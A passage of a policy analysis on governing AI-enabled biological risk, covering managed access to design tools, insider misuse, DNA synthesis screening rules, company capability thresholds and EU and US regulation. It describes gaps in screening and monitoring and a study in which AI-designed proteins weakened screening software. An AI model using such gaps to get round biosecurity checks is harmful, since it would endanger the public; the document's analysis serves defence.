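They also argue that people outside institutions have little reason to use tools capable of designing pandemic agents, since turning a design into anything useful takes a laboratory. This argument is convincing for the few most dangerous tools but much less so for the rest, particularly when a researcher is producing software or a forecast, which takes no laboratory.

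The companies' programmes are the hardest to enter. OpenAI asks for an authorised representative of an organisation, and Anthropic offers Mythos only to vetted organisations. The virologist would be limited to the standard models. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the safeguards on these models can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. Allowing scientific societies or community laboratories to sponsor applicants would be a simple improvement, provided that they could supervise the people they vouched for.

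### An insider with perfect credentials

Identity and affiliation checks would not stop a respected virologist who secretly wanted to do harm. If the virologist had a funded vaccine project and a supportive institution, they could pass every check by answering truthfully. Anthropic, for example, can ask individuals for a photo ID and a live selfie, but these confirm only who someone is.

Monitoring is the main remaining defence, and it works best when an insider strays from the declared project. Knowing a project's stated purpose helps reviewers avoid false alarms about honest scientists, but it also gives a dishonest one an excuse. If an insider has declared work on an influenza vaccine, a reviewer who sees sequences resembling influenza proteins will probably let the work continue. Feldman and colleagues accept that slow, careful misuse is hard to detect and that no access control fully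 solves the insider problem.

Scientists have come under suspicion in at least one case. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that some of the suspicious activity came through a platform whose users included virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. A company can evidently spot some suspicious use by people with scientific training, but the case doesn't show how much it misses.

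OpenAI monitors Rosalind Discovery more strictly than Rosalind Research, even though Research offers more capable models. This makes sense if careful vetting reduces the need for monitoring. But an insider is someone whom vetting failed to catch, so the most capable tier arguably needs at least as much monitoring. Anthropic's default retention period of 30 days may also be too short to detect misuse spread over a year, unless the company keeps records of suspicious activity for longer.

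A download is even riskier, because the host can no longer see what an insider does with the model. The NTI framework would let someone with a suitable project download even a level 4 model, under a licence that forbids sharing it. The licence deters careless users more than malicious ones. Carter and Butchello also mention a stronger option: letting approved users work with the weights inside a protected system that prevents copying. This should probably be the normal arrangement for level 4 models. Requiring a second person at the institution to approve unusual work would also help, because an insider would then need a colleague who colluded or failed to notice the misuse.

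### Careers, costs and fairness

Academic scientists have good reasons to resist managed access. Other researchers can check and build on a model they can download, and most journals and many funders require authors to share their data and tools. The team behind the epidemic model found few journals that would publish its results without open access to the model. A junior scientist who restricts a tool may also lose users and citations to a rival who doesn't.

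Journals can make exceptions. *Science* published the Microsoft study of DNA screening led by Bruce Wittmann, and Microsoft then put the study's riskier data and tools under tiered access with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). Reviewers can get full access to a model even if the public can't. A hosting platform could also show developers how many people use their work, which might count in a job application. These measures would reduce the conflict, but a developer who was careful alone would still be at a disadvantage. Funders and journals are better placed to start because they can change the rules for everyone at once.

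Hosting also costs money. Someone has to pay for computing power, build the API, check users and maintain the software after the student who wrote it has left. Carter and Butchello found that national laboratories could manage this easily but small organisations struggled. Carter and Butchello want funders to provide cheap or free computing to developers who follow suitable procedures, and to pay for shared platforms where needed.

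The cost might be manageable if only the riskiest tools needed full vetting. If levels 3 and 4 contained about as many tools as the Global Risk Index's red group, which has 13, a few large funders could plausibly host them all, and registration would be enough for many of the others. Companies can also pay for some users' access, as OpenAI does by sponsoring GPT-Rosalind for trusted developers of defences against biological threats.

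Checks on whether users are legitimate tend to favour people at rich, well-known institutions, and several of the experts Carter and Butchello interviewed worried about scientists in poorer countries. Automated checks may not recognise a small institute in one of these countries, so one interviewee wanted a person to make the decision. A platform run by the US government could also put off foreign users. Some scientists may not want to identify themselves because they fear their research interests will make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

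Open release is also unequal, because a free download is of little use to someone without the computers or expertise to run it. An API supplies both, so managed access could give a poorly funded laboratory more practical use of a tool than publishing the weights would. Whether it does depends on the price and the eligibility rules. OpenAI's offer for academic labs covers only US universities. In August 2026, Anthropic announced 10,000 free or discounted places for scientists around the world, but biologists who took one were still limited to its Opus models.

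### Tools that anyone can download

Neither proposal can control a tool whose weights are already public. Feldman and colleagues say the KYC scheme can apply to a tool only if its developers don't release it openly, but most of the tools in the index's red group were fully open-source. If an equally good open tool exists, restricting a new one will inconvenience honest users and do little to hinder an attacker.

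Managed access is therefore more worthwhile for a tool that can do something dangerous that no open tool can. Even then, the advantage may be temporary, since someone else may build and publish an equivalent. Feldman and colleagues suggest that the US government could slow this by using funding conditions or export controls to keep the most capable biological models on hosted services. Funding conditions would again not apply to privately funded developers, and US export controls would not stop a foreign group from publishing its own model.

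## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Synthesis screening means checking orders for DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, for signs of danger. A synthesis provider can refuse to make what an AI model designed, even when anyone can download the model.

### How a provider screens an order

The provider's software compares the order with sequences from known organisms. It looks for "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's guide to the US rules, the government's 2024 framework called for providers to examine each order in windows of 200 nucleotides (letters of DNA or RNA). The government planned to cut the window to 50 in October 2026, and the policy that has since replaced the framework also uses 50.

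A 50-letter match is very unlikely to occur by chance, because each position can hold one of four letters, which gives 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sequences. A match can still be a false alarm, because a dangerous bacterium shares many genes with its harmless relatives. The 2024 framework therefore let providers exempt sequences that met the definition but posed no known risk.

The provider also checks that customers are who they say they are and have a legitimate use for the order. DNA can change hands after it ships, so US guidance from 2023 extends this check to resellers and end users, according to ASPR. Everyone involved should keep a record of each transfer.

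If the software flags an order, a person at the company reviews it. Suppose a vaccine developer orders one gene from a dangerous virus. One gene cannot produce the virus, and the developer has an obvious reason to want it, so the reviewer would probably approve the order after confirming the details. If the customer had no laboratory and could not explain the purchase, the reviewer should refuse the order and report it to the authorities, usually the FBI in the United States.

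Screening offers much more protection when a provider checks both the sequence and the customer, because each check can catch some orders that the other misses. Comparing a sequence with those of known organisms reveals little about a design that resembles none of them, but the provider may still become suspicious if the customer has no clear reason to order it. An insider with excellent credentials will pass the customer check, but the software may flag the sequence they order.

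### Why many people prefer this point of control

DNA synthesis turns a design into a physical product, which a provider can refuse to ship. Providers are also far fewer than users of AI models, and companies that sell to laboratories have reputations to protect. The funder Sentinel Bio regards synthetic DNA and RNA as an outstanding "chokepoint" for governing biotechnology (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, 2026). The protein designers of Rosetta Commons likewise wanted the US government to prioritize screening over rules on models.

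Screening is also fairly easy on honest scientists. Most orders contain nothing alarming, and the customer may never notice the check.

Bloomfield and colleagues nevertheless consider screening necessary but insufficient, because they expect some dangerous orders to get through. Better AI models could lead to more of the designs that sequence comparison handles worst.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that a rule about synthesis doesn't cover the many ways scientists can alter DNA without making it from scratch (王, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 2026, a Chinese news report based on coverage in *Science*). Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one tool among many, and would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which also help against natural pandemics.

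### From voluntary checks to a federal framework

In 2002 scientists announced that they had made poliovirus from chemically synthesised DNA, which showed that someone could make a virus without a sample of it. Companies responded before the government did. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that private groups had written screening software for providers to use voluntarily by the mid-2000s. In 2009 several providers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to agree on common safeguards.

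The US health department, HHS, published its first screening guidance in 2010, concentrating on organisms and toxins that the law already regulated. Its broader but still voluntary successor, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), recommends that screening expand, as knowledge improves, to any sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity. This is closer to how Pannu and colleagues approached AI models, defining danger by function instead of by a list of organisms.

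The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, released by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in April 2024, directed funding agencies to require, within 180 days, that recipients of federal research money buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from providers that followed the framework. OSTP hoped that other funders would adopt the same requirement. But providers could declare their own compliance and choose their own screening software.

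Some institutions went further than the framework required. From 26 April 2025, Texas A&M University's *Guidance on Purchasing of Synthetic Nucleic Acids or Synthesis Equipment* (2025) applied the purchasing rule to all the university's life-science research, regardless of who funded it. California's own law imposed requirements only on the California State University system and did not explicitly mention manufacturers of synthesis machines, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key Policies*.

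Nine days after Texas A&M's rule took effect, the White House issued Executive Order 14292, which gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The May 2025 order also led to the new policy on dangerous gain-of-function research. Rutgers' *Federal Framework for Screening the Synthesis of Nucleic Acids* quotes the order's demand for screening that is "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable". Verification was the framework's main weakness, since nobody independent had to confirm a provider's declaration.

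### The national policy of November 2026

The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline. Its formal name is National Science and Technology Memorandum 6 (NSTM-6), the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. It phases in over 340 days and takes full effect in October 2027.

Anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another grantee, will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and synthesis machines from an "Adherent Supplier". To qualify, a supplier must send every order of 50 nucleotides or more through a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

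NIST will write the screening standards and decide how screeners identify sequences of concern. NTI reports that NIST will also test screeners and suppliers with simulated attempts to evade screening. HHS and the agriculture department will publish the list of approved suppliers, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from the research-training organisation CITI Program. Providers, machine manufacturers and resellers may meet the requirements jointly, so a small reseller need not build its own screening system.

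The policy is stricter than its predecessor about benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside the laboratory. After the sale, no provider sees what the owner makes. The 2024 framework addressed this mainly by placing obligations on manufacturers, including customer checks. Under NSTM-6, the machine must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, though limited offline use is allowed under conditions that NIST has verified. Moving the check from the purchase of the machine to each use is a considerable improvement, because a machine bought for legitimate purposes can later be misused.

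It applies only to new machines, however, and Gronvall notes that many older ones remain in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy machines back, but does not require them to. The gap should shrink as older machines wear out, though paying to replace them would shrink it sooner.

Suppliers already had to report suspicious orders under the 2024 framework. Now the screener will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities, the supplier will report any concern it cannot resolve, and NIST will standardise the procedures and time limits. A supplier that doesn't want to lose a customer will therefore be less able to keep a doubtful order quiet. But the authorities may receive many reports about harmless work, so the system's usefulness will depend a good deal on how well the screeners avoid false alarms.

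Grantees that violate the policy can lose federal funding for up to five years, as under the 2025 order, and can face claims under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. NTI points out that one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Because it would be hard to make sure that nobody used privately bought DNA in a federally funded experiment, a university has good reason to apply one purchasing rule to everyone, as Texas A&M did. The policy may therefore affect more university purchases than its wording requires.

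王 reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Endy also warns that NIST has a lot to do in little time, with uncertain funding. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects the policy to make misuse harder, but thinks that some important terms are vague and that the minimum length may leave a gap. Esvelt also expects a heavy workload for biosafety officers.

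NIST's funding is probably the most urgent of these problems. Suppliers can qualify only through screeners that NIST has verified. If NIST is late, the government will have to postpone the deadline, accept untested screeners or leave grantees with nowhere to buy DNA. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* describes an existing programme in this field, so the agency does not have to start from nothing.

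### Buyers with no federal money

A start-up with venture capital could use an AI model to design a set of proteins and order the DNA for them the next day. NSTM-6 would place no duty on the start-up. A large provider that also served universities would probably screen the order anyway, because running one system for all customers is simpler than running two. A company that sold only to private customers might not screen the order at all, and neither it nor the start-up would have broken the policy.

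NSTM-6 says that agencies should implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI found no mechanism for achieving this. The policy's preamble also says that responsible companies have had to compete with others that skip safeguards. Grant conditions give providers a reason to screen if they want federally funded customers, but they do little to change the incentives of companies without such customers.

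The chance of detecting a dangerous order depends on both how many companies screen and how accurately they do it, so it can be lower than either rate alone. Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030 include having more than 80% of providers and benchtop manufacturers screen both orders and customers, and having 90% of providers correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. If the industry just reached both figures, and the 90% applied to the companies that screened, a dangerous order placed with a randomly chosen company would have a 72% chance of detection (0.8 × 0.9). The real chance might be higher, since the largest companies handle more orders and many of them already screen. It would be lower if a malicious buyer knew which companies did not screen.

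Monrad and colleagues include "strategic ambiguity" among the goals, meaning that attackers should not be able to tell easily which providers might let an order through. They also want DNA to stay cheap and easy to get for legitimate customers. Strategic ambiguity is in some tension with the public list of approved suppliers, which grantees need to comply. A law that covered every supplier would remove most of this tension, because the list would no longer distinguish one legal seller from another.

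An intermediate step would be to apply the rule to organisations instead of grants, so that any organisation with federal research money had to follow it for all its purchases. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the AI policy group ARI, supported this approach. The rule would then cover all purchases by universities and companies with some federal grants, but a start-up with no federal funding would still be exempt.

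### The June 2026 appeal to Congress

On 3 June 2026, a large group of scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials published a letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory. Two US policy organisations, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, organised it. The trade publication GEN printed the full text in *Open Letter* (2026) and reported that supporters ranged from the chief executives of major AI laboratories to critics of AI. Executives from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic joined, according to *Tech Leaders Say AI-Created Bioweapons Are Getting Too Easy To Make* (Williams, 2026).

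The signatories asked for a law that would impose three main duties. Providers of synthetic DNA and RNA, and manufacturers of the machines that make them, would have to screen requests for sequences of concern and confirm that customers were legitimate before shipping. Providers would also have to record orders and sequence data so that investigators could trace a threat that screening had missed. The signatories wanted Congress to act in the current session. They also suggested that states consider requirements based on existing federal and industry guidelines, to avoid conflicting laws.

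Recordkeeping is the most interesting of these requests because it still has some value when screening fails. An order may look harmless by itself and become suspicious only after later events. The signatories also expect traceability to deter misuse, which is plausible for people who hope to avoid arrest but less so for those who don't expect to survive or don't care about being identified. Records also create a risk, because a company's unpublished sequences can be valuable trade secrets. A law would have to specify who could inspect the records and when.

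The letter is more careful about AI than some of the headlines about it. It states that AI systems outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields, but calls the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed". The signatories base their case on the long-standing biosecurity argument and the speed of AI progress, so a reader who doubts that chatbots help novices much could still sign.

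AI executives had little to lose by signing, because the duties would fall on synthesis companies. Their support is therefore weaker evidence of a willingness to accept regulation than it may seem. Support from synthesis companies is stronger evidence, because they would have to comply. NTI reports that major US providers have endorsed legislation covering the entire domestic market. They also have a commercial reason to support it, since a universal rule would impose similar costs on competitors that do not screen. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, among the dangers for legislators. One safeguard would be to make verified screening services affordable for small providers, so that the rule does not keep out new competitors.

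### The bills in Congress

Congress has bipartisan bills in both chambers. The Senate bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), is sponsored by Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would require all providers that sell to US customers to screen orders, whoever funded the purchase. According to *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, a Washington Examiner opinion article in favour of universal screening, the bill would also set up audits and tests with simulated attacks, and order a review of all the government's biosecurity powers aimed at streamlining them. Williams adds that companies would have to keep records to help future investigations.

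The House bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced on 31 August 2026 and referred to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. Its stated purpose is to improve the security of nucleic acid synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce", according to the bill tracker PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Like the Senate bill, it therefore treats DNA as a traded product, which Congress can regulate even if the buyer has no federal grant. Without the reference to foreign commerce, a US company could screen only its domestic customers.

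NTI sees strengths in both bills and wants their sponsors to merge them. The merged law would differ from the two executive policies in these ways:

| | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 | Merged law that NTI wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | Those by recipients of federal life-science funding | The same | All, whether the buyer is in the United States or abroad |
| Check on the supplier | The supplier's own declaration | NIST verifies screeners, and HHS lists suppliers | Binding rules from the Commerce Department, with testing by NIST |
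| Benchtop machines | Duties on the manufacturer | New machines refuse unauthorised jobs | Screening and customer checks apply to every manufacturer |
| Updating | None fixed in law | Review at least every four years | Rules within a year of enactment, then a review every two years |

NTI also proposes that NIST test screeners against AI-designed sequences. This division of work makes sense because NIST has technical expertise but is not mainly a regulator, while the Commerce Department, its parent agency, can issue binding rules. A two-year review is more realistic than a four-year one for a technology that changes this fast.

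A law would last longer than an executive policy. ARI warned in 2025 that changes between administrations could undermine the market for screening, because a company will hesitate to buy a system that the next president may make unnecessary. The replacement of the 2024 framework shows that the concern was justified. But a law is harder to correct, so Congress would do better to set the basic duty to screen in law and leave the sequence lists, minimum lengths and test methods to regulators.

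Neither bill had become law when NTI made its proposal in mid-November. A House science subcommittee had held a hearing on biotechnology and biosecurity in September, with Gronvall among the witnesses, according to the House Science Committee's *Balancing Biotechnology Innovation and Biosecurity*. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. NTI hopes the legislation will be enacted early in the next Congress, so sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

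A separate bipartisan bill, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, focuses on NIST's technical work. It could ease the capacity shortage that worries Endy, but better standards alone would not oblige the start-up's supplier to use them.

### Rules in other countries

The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* covers everyone who supplies or uses synthetic DNA and RNA in the country, regardless of who pays. It supplements existing laws on dangerous materials but, as guidance, carries no penalties of its own for providers that fail to screen. NSTM-6, by contrast, carries serious penalties but covers a narrower group of buyers.

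In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a stronger approach, a Biotech Act that would legally require companies that sell in the EU to screen orders. The European Parliament and the member states had to agree before it could become law. Such a law would cover the privately funded buyers whom NSTM-6 misses. Hopkins also lists New Zealand as having an initiative parallel to the American one.

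US rules could influence providers elsewhere even without a treaty. A foreign company that wants to sell to American universities will need to become an Adherent Supplier, and may then use the screening system it builds for all its customers. Hopkins argues that access to the US market could spread screening in this way, and recommends aligning the rules with international technical standards and building up independent screening companies. The argument is persuasive for large exporters, but much less so for small providers that serve only their own region and may have the weakest checks.

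### A flaw repaired before publication

In October 2025, a team led by Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI-designed proteins could make the DNA screening software then in use less effective, and that updating the software restored much of the protection.

The Microsoft team handled this finding much as computer security researchers usually handle a flaw, by telling the people who could fix it and giving them time before announcing it. The team worked with synthesis companies and developers of screening software, alerted the US government, and held back publication while the developers prepared and distributed updates.

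No participant could have done all this alone, because Microsoft understood the design tools, the software developers could change their products, and the synthesis companies could apply the changes to real orders. The case also went well partly because the people who found the flaw wanted to help and already knew whom to call. They had no obligation to report it, and no rule required every provider to install the update. A less experienced academic group with a similar finding might have published at once or told nobody.

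The repair was also incomplete, and it dealt with the design tools of its time. Newer models may create problems it does not cover, so defenders will have to repeat the exercise. NIST's tests under NSTM-6 could make this routine if the agency has enough money and access to current models. NIST will need help from AI companies, which are likely to learn of new design capabilities before NIST does and would need a dependable way to warn it.

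## Rules and commitments for general-purpose AI companies

NIST can prepare for a new design capability only if someone reports it, and reporting by AI companies still depends largely on promises they wrote themselves. Anthropic, for example, has promised to keep certain safeguards on any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, but it can rewrite that promise with its board's approval. A promise is stronger when outsiders can examine the evidence and publish their disagreement, although the company still makes the decision. A legal duty is stronger still because a public authority can enforce it, even if the company changes its mind.

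### How company thresholds work

A company's safety framework defines thresholds for dangerous abilities and the safeguards the company will apply once a model crosses them. Company staff test each new model, judge whether it has crossed a threshold and choose safeguards to match. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2.

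At CB-1, the lower threshold for help with known weapons, Anthropic applies classifiers that block dangerous requests, with exemptions for trusted users. It also pays people to report ways around the safeguards and protects the model's weights against theft. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company commits to these protections whatever its competitors do.

CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it instead of recruiting a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps hundreds. The policy measures the model's help against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Without this fixed date, each new model might seem to add little to the one before, even as the total help kept growing.

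At CB-2, Anthropic would extend its existing protections to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and share what it learned with policymakers. It thinks the whole industry should do more, including securing weights against well-resourced thieves, but it does not promise to meet that standard alone. Earlier versions of the policy promised to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable regardless of what rivals did. Anthropic now argues that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. That worry is reasonable, but the current policy makes the strictest safeguards depend on what competitors do.

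OpenAI and Google have thresholds too. The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (revised April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | CB-1: significant help for people with basic training to make and use a known kind of weapon | High: meaningful help for people with basic training to create a known threat | Help for people with low to medium resources that adds to expected harm on a severe scale |
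| Upper threshold | CB-2: can replace the scarce experts needed to develop a novel weapon | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people | None |
| Placement of models | Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 (autumn 2026): between the two thresholds | ChatGPT agent (July 2025): treated as High | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025): below the threshold |

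The OpenAI and Google classifications are more than a year old, so they don't establish which level GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4 belongs to. The companies also measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI's lower threshold compares it with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's upper threshold uses 2023. A model could therefore reach "High" or "CB-1" without reaching the other, although the two describe similar concerns.

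### Models close to the upper threshold

Anthropic has placed Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and three successive Mythos models in its band between CB-1 and CB-2. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, the document that reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic acknowledged that it placed the model below CB-2 only "with some uncertainty".

Anthropic gave specialists two research problems to work on with Mythos 5.2, one on bacteriophages and one on rare-earth elements. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. Of the 16 people who worked on the bacteriophage problem, 13 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above three out of ten for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its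 ideas were.

Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews the safety documents for major AI releases, agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but objects that Anthropic has not explained what result would have reached it. Mowshowitz also doubts that this kind of testing would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happens. Anthropic concedes part of this point in its policy, where it says it does not think it can specify in advance which tests will settle the question.

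Outsiders also have trouble checking the judgement because much of the evidence behind it is hard to repeat. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an independent assessment of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, found that Anthropic relied heavily on studies with human participants. Such studies are probably more realistic than automated tests, but they are slow to run. To MCNAIR's knowledge, the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May 2026.

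Anthropic also controls the definition of the CB-2 threshold. It revised the threshold on 26 May 2026 to track the danger better, and described the change as a clarification. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new wording requires the model to substitute for world-leading expertise.

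Mythos 5 followed within weeks. Anthropic judged that it fell below CB-2 but said the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. The company also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which sounds closer to the old wording than to the new one.

Anthropic's new wording is more precise, and the company published both the revision and its doubts. This sequence does not show that Anthropic changed the threshold to avoid crossing it. But a company acting in bad faith could have made the same change and given the same reason, and the public would have had no good way to tell the difference.

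The thresholds also leave the company largely free to decide how strict its safeguards are. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and could make the 85% cut that Constantin reported without revising either threshold or getting outside approval. The change may well have been right.

### The European Union's legal duty

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce biological risks if they provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category it ties mainly to training compute. The European Commission's AI Office supervises them. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

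The Act describes these duties only in general terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Companies that sign it, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agree to write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each covered model. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet their duties under the Act. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, notes that the Code also informs how the Commission assesses companies that choose another way to comply.

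GovAI's main criticism is that providers still have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risk and what they tell the AI Office. Providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so the office cannot easily compare their results. In an earlier count by Epoch AI, automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of the biological evaluations in Anthropic's published reports, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

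The written reports also varied. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro against a common reporting standard. They chose these three because their documentation was among the most detailed available, so reporting on other models is probably worse.

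A regulator that received the results for Mythos 5.2 could see that graders' estimates had risen from 8.4 to 15 working days since Opus 5.5, but it could not compare either number with a Google model's score on a multiple-choice test. GovAI therefore wants providers to report uplift in a standard format. Comparable reports would help the AI Office notice when one company accepts a risk that another has refused, though they would not prove that a model is safe.

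Four other recommendations have priority among GovAI's nine:

- Providers would evaluate the versions they offer through trusted-access programmes, as well as the version for the general public.
- They would set up procedures for monitoring models after release, passing worrying findings to the right people and reporting incidents.
- They would report how well their safeguards withstand attempts at biological misuse.
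- Each capability threshold would have a named response.

The recommendation on trusted access addresses an obvious gap, because a test of Fable 5.2's safeguards reveals little about what a vetted organisation could do with Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards. Naming responses in advance would be at least as valuable, because it would make it harder for a company to wait until it has found a dangerous ability before deciding what to do.

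GovAI acknowledges that some of its recommendations need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code. The office should probably start with the reporting format. Reporting in a common format would be a modest burden for companies that already run the tests, and later rules could build on those reports.

### Voluntary access and export controls in the United States

US federal policy officially relies on voluntary cooperation. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed agencies on 2 June to design a framework for early government access to powerful models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.

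The order does not mention biology, so a model that was excellent at designing viruses but mediocre at hacking would not meet its definition. An essay in Just Security, a law and policy journal, calls the classified benchmark a solid basis for reviewing models but argues that the review should have been binding. The order includes no such benchmark for biological risk.

The order also disclaims any power to create a mandatory licence. But ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a secret letter ordering it to block foreign nationals, wherever they were, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts that Anthropic responded by withdrawing the models from everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government knew this was the only way to comply and used export controls to stop the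 release altogether. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with officials. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission to launch the model broadly.

Adam Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October. Conner had made the argument two months earlier in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. Conner argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that the steps together let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may use it. The order against Anthropic also made it riskier for any other company to refuse a request.

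Conner, who works for a progressive think tank, and R Street, a free-market one, have reached similar conclusions. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* describes the Commerce Department's directive as the preclearance regime that the June order had ruled out.

Conner is persuasive about the effect on companies, though the evidence comes from only two cases in one month. "Licensing" may even be too generous a word, because licence applicants can usually read the standard, submit evidence and appeal a refusal. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that Anthropic lost access to its own market under criteria the public has never seen. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, so outsiders don't know which models it covers or whether companies may still share them with foreign governments.

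The legal basis is uncertain too. The Harvard Law Review essay asks whether a company has "exported" anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and gets a reply. If a court ruled that it had not, the government could lose its main way to stop a hosted model. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* describes the June order as part of a broader pattern of governing by executive discretion instead of ordinary rules.

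There is still a case for giving the government the power to stop a dangerous release. Rozenshtein, a law professor writing in Lawfare, notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for such a power in the same month. Amodei wanted a third-party assessment to come first, and protection against political favouritism. Conner accepts that action against Mythos may have been legitimate and suggests that Congress could authorise temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Such a law would be a much better basis for stopping a biologically dangerous model than another secret letter.

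The U.S. government has a way to test AI models for biological risks. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to give it models with few or no guardrails, and Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to similar terms in 2024, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The NIH takes part in the government's testing group, TRAINS, so the group presumably has access to biological expertise, but it has not disclosed its benchmarks.

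NIST has published one comparison, between the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and other models. It used nine public benchmarks and one internal benchmark, covering fields such as coding, mathematics and natural science. Those tests measure general ability and would not show whether a model had crossed a biological threshold. The government could publish which kinds of ability it tests and what happens after a worrying result, though it is sensible to keep the most hazardous questions secret.

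### State laws that cover biological harm

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines catastrophic risk to include a model giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological weapon, if the result could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing such risks, and must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. A violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

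SB 53 turns some company promises into legal duties. A developer could face a penalty for ignoring a biological threshold it had published, but it would still choose the threshold itself. Anthropic handles its SB 53 duties in a separate compliance framework, so a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy may not be enforceable unless that framework repeats it.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also covers biological weapons and gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. But the law firm Pillsbury reported in June 2026 that a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws. If Congress overrode California's reporting duty without replacing it, the United States would lose one of its few binding rules on biological risk from general-purpose models.

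### Outside evaluators

A company has some good reasons to judge its own models. Its staff know them best, can handle hazardous results in private and can act quickly. But the company also profits from releasing them, defines what counts as dangerous, chooses many of the tests and decides how much evidence to publish.

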